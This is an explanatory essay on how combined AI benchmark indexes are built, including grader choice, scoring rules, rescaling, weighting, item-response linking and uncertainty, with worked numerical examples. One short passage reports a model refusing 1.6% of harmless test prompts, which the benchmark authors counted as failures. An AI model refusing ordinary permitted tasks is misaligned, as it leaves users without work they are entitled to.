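Few buyers want to compare dozens of benchmarks, so several organisations run a suite of them and publish one combined score. A mixed suite contains both verifiable and non-verifiable tasks, so its combined score is built from numbers with different meanings. The suite's makers choose the tasks, assign each a grader, set a scoring rule, put the scores on one scale, weight them and estimate the uncertainty. Every step except the last can change which model ranks first.

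### Choosing tasks and graders

The cheapest suite to run contains only tasks that a program can grade. LiveBench, released in 2024, for example, contains only questions with objectively correct answers and uses no model judges. This avoids judges' errors but excludes requests such as writing a travel guide.

Suppose a program could check 30% of the work in an office, and a model succeeds on 90% of that part and 50% of the rest. It succeeds on 62% of all the work, but an automatically graded suite would report 90%. If $v$ is the checkable share of the work, and $s_v$ and $s_u$ are the model's success rates on the checkable and uncheckable parts, the suite overstates the true rate by

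$$(1-v)(s_v - s_u).$$

The bias disappears if the model is equally good at both parts, but the suite can't test this because it doesn't measure $s_u$.

Automatic grading also affects which tasks a benchmark can include from fields that seem easy to check. Each problem in Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has to be unsolved and reasonably interesting, and also happen to have a solution that a program can verify. Greg Burnham, who reviews the problems, called these constraints "somewhat unnatural" on an Epoch AI podcast. An equally important question whose answer is a long written argument would be hard to include.

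On the same podcast, Tom Adamczewski described MirrorCode, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The original program determines exactly what the new one should output. Adamczewski thinks models can keep working on such tasks for so long partly because the precise specification lets them tell how much progress they have made. If he is right, the precise specification makes the task easier to do as well as easier to grade.

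Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes standard reasoning benchmarks as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do in several hours. It recommends giving up at least one of these features. A benchmark maker who gives up easy grading could enter models in contests where people already judge each other's work, such as a short-story competition or the selection of articles for a law review. These evaluations take more time and money, and can't be repeated for every new model.

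The difficulty of the questions also affects how far apart models score. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, but Artificial Analysis counts only 40 in its main index, having dropped the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models solved all 30 of the easier questions, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set, so dropping those questions nearly doubles the gap between them.

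*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) got a similar effect by selecting questions that distinguish models well and that stronger models rarely fail when weaker ones succeed. The ranking of models stayed much the same with about 35% of the original questions. But the average score of Qwen3-32B rose from 69.1% to 92.3%, while that of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 42.9% to 38.3%, so the gap between them roughly doubled.

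The makers then assign a grader to each task. It makes sense to use a mechanical check wherever one works, answer matching where a reference answer exists, and a judge for the rest. In AutomationBench-AA, for example, agents carry out office workflows in simulated apps, and a program can grade all of the work by inspecting the apps' final state. The program gives credit for each objective the agent completed, but gives zero if the agent broke something it should have left alone.

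When a benchmark uses several judges, its makers also have to decide which judge grades each part. AA-Briefcase uses a panel of three models from different companies, which reduces the advantage of any one model family. However, Artificial Analysis always assigns each rubric criterion to the same judge, so that every tested model faces the same standard on it.

Scores from two suites may not be directly comparable even when the tasks are the same. Surge AI created GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long professional documents, and Artificial Analysis runs the same 100 tasks. But the companies use different judges and supply the documents to the models in different ways, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the results directly.

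### Fixing the scoring rule

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the scoring rule alone. The benchmark, released in November, has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in 136 families, each with four versions of the same task. Eighteen models answered each prompt six times, and a model judge compared the answers with a reference answer or a rubric.

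The same answers give very different scores under four rules.

| What counts as success | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of four answers to a prompt is right | 97.9% | 98.4% | 94.2% |
| A single answer is right | 97.8% | 97.3% | 91.2% |
| All four answers to a prompt are right | 97.5% | 95.8% | 87.8% |
| All 16 answers to a family are right | 92.4% | 86.9% | 63.0% |

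The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Opus trails Astra by 6.6 points under the single-answer rule and by 29.4 points under the strictest one. The top of the ranking can also change, with Sol slightly ahead of Astra if one success in four is enough, though that difference is well within the margin of error.

To calculate the strictest score, Kelly and colleagues find the chance that four answers drawn from a prompt's six would all be right, then multiply the chances for the four prompts in a family. If a model answered prompt $j$ correctly $c_j$ times, the family's score is

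$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

Suppose a model answers each of a family's four prompts six times and gets one of the 24 answers wrong. Its single-try accuracy is 23/24, or 96%. On the prompt with the wrong answer, five of the 15 possible sets of four answers are entirely correct, so that prompt scores one third. The other three prompts score 1, and the family's score is therefore 33%.

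If Astra's failures were independent, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would imply a score of $0.978^{16}$, or 70%. It scored 92.4% because most of its failures fall on a few prompts that it gets wrong every time. Two models can therefore differ in consistency but have the same single-try accuracy, which is the usual headline score.

Which rule to use depends on how people will use the model. Someone who can recognise a right answer and try again may care mainly about the first row of the table. A company that runs a model thousands of times a day without checking its output should care more about the last row. Even the strictest figure doesn't show how reliable models are on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed while they were writing the benchmark.

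The rule also has to cover responses that contain no answer. Opus refused in 1.6% of attempts, and Kelly and colleagues counted these as failures because the tasks are harmless. Counting the refusals as correct would raise Opus's strictest score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, shows how a scoring rule can reward caution. Its accuracy score has a weight of 10% in the Artificial Analysis index, and one minus its hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. The hallucination rate here means the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of the questions and would guess right on a tenth of the others. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, its accuracy is 55% but its hallucination rate is 100%, so it earns 5.5 points on the index. If it instead admits that it doesn't know, it earns 5 points for accuracy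 and 5 for not hallucinating, which is 4.5 more points for the same knowledge.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Suppose a suite contains one exact-match benchmark and one rubric-graded benchmark. Model A scores 92 on the first and 55 on the second, and model B scores 84 and 61. The plain averages are 73.5 for A and 72.5 for B, so A leads by one point.

But the models in the comparison might range from 60 to 95 on exact match and only from 50 to 65 on the rubric. In a plain average, the exact-match benchmark then has much more influence on the ranking, because its scores differ more. A common remedy is to rescale each score so that the lowest observed result becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

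$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}.$$

| | Exact match | Rubric | Plain average | Rescaled exact match | Rescaled rubric | Rescaled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 55 | **73.5** | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Model B | 84 | 61 | 72.5 | 0.69 | 0.73 | **0.71** |

Now B leads. Rescaling gives the two benchmarks equal influence, but it does so just by changing their weights, so the second result is not necessarily fairer. Dividing by ranges of 35 and 15 and then averaging ranks the models exactly as a weighted average of the original scores would, with a weight of 30% on exact match and 70% on the rubric.

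A is 8 points ahead on exact match and 6 behind on the rubric. If the rubric has a weight of $w$, A leads when

$$8(1-w) > 6w, \quad \text{or} \quad w < 57\%.$$

A wins under the plain average, which sets $w$ at 50%, and B wins under rescaling, which sets it at 70%. Neither is the true result, because the scores don't determine how many rubric points an exact-match point is worth. That depends on what the model will be used for. A firm that mostly needs correct calculations could reasonably set $w$ at 20%, and one that mostly needs reports could set it at 80%.

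The observed ranges are a poor basis for the choice because they depend on which models are compared. Suppose we add a weak model that scores 60 on exact match and 20 on the rubric. The rubric's range grows from 15 points to 45, and its implied weight falls from 70% to 44%. A now leads B by 0.85 to 0.80, although neither model's answers have changed.

Score ranges often differ, even among benchmarks graded by programs. Across the 11 open models that Qian and colleagues tested, scores ranged from 56% to 95% on ARC, a set of science questions, but only from 11% to 32% on IFBench, which checks format rules. In a plain average of the two, ARC would have nearly twice as much influence as IFBench on the gap between the best and worst models.

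Fixed limits avoid the dependence on other models. For a multiple-choice test, the lower limit could be the score from guessing, so 62.5% on a four-option test would become 50%, halfway from chance to a perfect score. For a rubric, the limits could be the lowest and highest possible marks. The makers can also compare mean win rates, which count how often a model beats the others on each benchmark. With only A and B, each wins once, and they tie. Win rates need no common scale, but they treat a one-point lead the same as a 30-point lead, and they again depend on the other models.

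### Weights in published suites

HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is a family of suites that share the same software. *HELM Lite* (2023) lists tasks by response type, such as short answer or multiple choice. HELM Capabilities (2025) is more mixed and gives equal weight to MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, Omni-MATH (difficult mathematics problems), and WildBench (real user requests). Programs grade the first three, and language models compare Omni-MATH answers with reference answers. Only WildBench is scored with models' ratings, which the suite rescales from a 1 to 10 range to a 0 to 1 range.

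This rescaling uses fixed limits, but WildBench can still have less than a fifth of the influence on the ranking. If the judges gave every competent model an average between 7 and 8.5, the rescaled scores would run only from 0.67 to 0.83, a range of about 0.17. A mathematics benchmark on which the same models scored between 0.3 and 0.7 would affect the ranking more than twice as much.

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also averages its scores. It uses seven benchmarks, one of which is graded by a model. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, HELM's developers put the software into maintenance mode in June 2026, so newer suites are a better guide to current practice.

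Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from October 2026, combines nine evaluations. It gives 25% of the weight to each of four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The breakdown below sorts the weights by grader.

| How the evaluation is graded | Evaluations | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, state checks or a grading server | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), CritPt v2 (10%), AutomationBench-AA (5%) | 40% |
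| A model compares the answer with a reference | AA-Omniscience (15%), HLE-Diamond (10%) | 25% |
| Tests and a model judge | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%) | 15% |
| Model judges | AA-Briefcase (15%), GDP.pdf (5%) | 20% |

Judges therefore affect up to 35% of the index, compared with 20% in the June version, whose weights Artificial Analysis (2026) also published. All of that 20% came from GDPval-AA. The share that depends wholly on judges hasn't changed, and the increase comes from FrontierCode, where a judge supplements the tests.

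AA-Briefcase's Elo rating can't go straight into an average of percentages. Artificial Analysis converts it with

$$\frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000},$$

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had the highest rating at launch, 1812, gets 0.656. A lead of 100 Elo points, or 64% of comparisons won, becomes five percentage points on this scale and 0.75 points on the index. If the company had divided by 1000 instead, the same lead would be worth 1.5 points. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, so a choice like this could decide which model comes first.

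Here too, benchmarks with equal weights can affect the index unequally. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each count for 15%. Opus scored 18 points higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on FrontierCode, which adds 2.7 points to the gap between them on the index. It scored 46 points higher on Terminal-Bench-Science, which adds 6.9 points.

Changing the suite can also change the gap between models. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. Artificial Analysis reports that the best open-weight model in version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed most on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, where it was 31 and 25 points behind Opus. These two evaluations account for about 7 of the 12 points, although they have only a quarter of the weight. Neither uses a judge without a reference answer, so judges' tastes don't explain this part of the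 gap. A reader who saw only the two overall gaps might mistake the effect of the new tests for open models suddenly falling behind.

### Linking benchmarks that different models have taken

A weighted average needs a score from every model on every benchmark. But developers rarely run old models on new tests, and an old test can't separate models that all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses both problems by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

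The method comes from educational testing, where students may take exams of different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

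*A benchmark is a sensor* suggests where such differences could come from. If all the questions are about equally hard, a benchmark is very sensitive within a narrow range of ability, because models just below that range fail most of them and models just above it pass most of them. If difficulty varies widely, the benchmark covers a wider range but has fewer questions at each level.

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model has taken only a hard one, and a third model has taken both. Assume that both tests have a slope of 0.1.

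| | Easy test | Hard test | Capability relative to the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| Linking model | 88% | 50% | +20 |
| New model | Not taken | 73% | +30 |

The old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. The linking model scores 88% on the easy test, so it must be 20 points more capable than the old model. Its 50% score on the hard test means that test is 20 points more difficult than the easy one. The new model scores 73% on the hard test, which places it 10 points above the linking model and 30 points above the old one. The formula also predicts that the new model would score about 95% on the easy test.

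The result depends on the slopes. If the easy test's slope were 0.2, the linking model would be only 10 points above the old model, and the new model only 20. Epoch AI also estimates the slopes from the data, so it needs many models that have taken overlapping sets of tests. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

Nobody sets weights for the 41 benchmarks, but the formula implies them. Epoch AI also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, as a standard deviation $\sigma_b$ that shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%. Combining the two formulas shows that a score $\mu$ provides information about a model's capability roughly in proportion to

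$$\frac{\alpha_b^2\, \mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma_b^2}.$$

If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, a score of 50% on ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as a score of 50% on WeirdML. On either benchmark, a score of 95% would count about a fifth as much as a score of 50%.

The formula assumes a single capability and has no term for how a benchmark is graded. If a judged writing benchmark ranks models differently from most of the other benchmarks, the program will probably fit it with a shallow slope or a lot of noise, either of which reduces its influence on the index. That is sensible if the disagreement comes from a bad judge. But real differences in writing ability would look the same in the data, and the index would barely reflect them.

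The formula also determines the index's units. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated capability rose linearly over time, even though the method uses no dates. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain as a rise from 85 to 100. The linear trend is useful for forecasting scores, but it doesn't show that models gained the same amount of ability each year.

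The suites compare as follows.

| Suite | Judged share | How it rescales scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | One benchmark of five | Marks from 1 to 10 become 0 to 1 | Equal |
| LiveBench | None | All scores are already percentages | Equal for each category |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 | 20% wholly and 15% partly | Elo ratings use fixed limits | 5% to 15% for each evaluation |
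| Epoch Capabilities Index | Not fixed | Uses estimated difficulties and slopes | Implied by the fit |

### Reporting the uncertainty

Uncertainty in the individual benchmark scores carries over into the combined score. For models A and B, suppose the exact-match benchmark has 500 questions and the rubric benchmark has 100 tasks whose scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between the models is 2.0 points on exact match and 3.5 points on the rubric.

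A leads by 1.0 point in the plain average, with a standard error of 2.0, and B leads by 0.09 in the rescaled average, with a standard error of 0.12. Neither ranking is statistically secure, and their disagreement is partly noise. Rescaling also gave the rubric's noise more weight by stretching the narrow range of rubric scores. Because both models answered the same questions, analyzing the difference on each question would usually give a smaller standard error.

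Some of the evaluations in the Artificial Analysis index are small. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, and Opus passed 59% of its attempts. If Opus always passes some of the tasks and always fails the others, the standard error from the choice of tasks is 5.9 points. That becomes 0.9 points on the index, almost as much as Opus's lead over Astra, from just one of the nine evaluations. Repeating each task three times doesn't reduce this error, because it adds no new tasks.

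The four prompts in a family of Humanity's First Exam are variants of one task, so they provide less evidence than four unrelated prompts. Kelly and colleagues therefore estimate uncertainty by resampling whole families. Astra's single-try score has a margin of error of ±1.5 points, and its score for getting all 16 answers right has a margin of ±4.3. Requiring all 16 answers to be right separates models more widely but makes each score less certain.

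Epoch AI publishes a 90% credible interval for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores it fixes at 130 and 150. If the assumptions behind an interval are right, there is a 90% probability that the model's capability lies inside it. The intervals show how uncertain each model's position is relative to the two fixed scores. They don't account for the possibility that one number is the wrong way to describe a model.

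None of these margins accounts for the choice of weights. For models A and B, the makers could report that A leads whenever the rubric gets less than 57% of the weight. With more benchmarks, they could recalculate the ranking under many reasonable sets of weights and report how often each model comes first. Grader error also needs a separate allowance.

### Comparing task types fairly

Model A's scores of 92 on verifiable tasks and 55 on judged ones don't show that it is worse at judged tasks, because the rubric may just be harder to satisfy. A fair comparison has to hold more things constant.

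| Design | What it holds constant | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same questions in both formats | Subject and required knowledge | The skills that each format needs |
| Match the tasks for difficulty | Roughly how hard the tasks are | Subject, and what is hard for a model |
| Have people do both kinds of task | The standard of comparison | Which people take part |

The same questions can appear in two formats only if they have definite answers. For example, a model could give just the final figure for each of 200 tax problems, then write a letter explaining each result to a client. Exact match would grade the figures, and tax advisers would decide whether each letter was good enough to send. If model A scored 92% on the figures and 70% on the letters, while model B scored 84% and 78%, A would have lost 16 more points than B on the same problems. This comparison couldn't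 show whether A was worse at explaining or the advisers disliked its style.

When a task has no verifiable version, the suite's makers can match it with verifiable tasks of similar difficulty. For example, they could choose coding tasks and report-writing tasks that professionals complete acceptably at about the same rate and in about the same time. Grading both kinds as pass or fail helps because both scores are then success rates.

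But tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. While developing Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each of 315 prompts. People were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic prompts (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%). On the final set, models scored 98% on mathematical and algorithmic prompts and 83% on visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The two sets of prompts weren't identical, and the writers had chosen prompts that models failed, which may exaggerate the contrast. Even so, matching tasks by human difficulty would not have made them equally hard for these models.

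Human baselines make the scores easier to interpret. Suppose professionals average 80 on the exact-match benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10, and 58 on the rubric, with a standard deviation of 6. A's rubric score of 55 is only half a standard deviation below the professional average, so it no longer looks like a serious weakness. Its exact-match score of 92 is 1.2 standard deviations above average. B is 0.4 standard deviations above average on exact match and 0.5 above on the rubric. These figures depend on which professionals the makers recruit, but not on which other models are in the comparison.

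The same graders should also score both human and model answers. Epoch AI gives the example of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions.

Human and model scores also need to use the same scoring rule to be comparable. On the final prompts of Humanity's First Exam, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores. The models' 86% for answering all four versions of a task correctly four times has no human equivalent, because no one tested people that way. If people's mistakes were independent, they would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time. Their real consistency could be much higher, but the study didn't measure it, so it can't be compared with the models'.

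Where none of these designs is practical, reporting separate subscores at least keeps the information that an average discards. On HLE-Diamond, Opus led GPT-6 Astra by four points overall, but Artificial Analysis reports that both scored 78% on the reasoning half. The whole gap came from the knowledge half, where Opus scored 58% and Astra 50%. A buyer whose staff will give the model all the relevant documents may not care about it.

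A model's overall index score also doesn't show how it did on each evaluation. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader overall but had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Six different models led at least one of the nine evaluations. A mixed suite could publish separate subscores for mechanically checked, answer-matched and judged tasks, alongside the usual subscores for subjects such as coding and science. Readers could then apply their own weights and see whether a model's lead depends on the judges.
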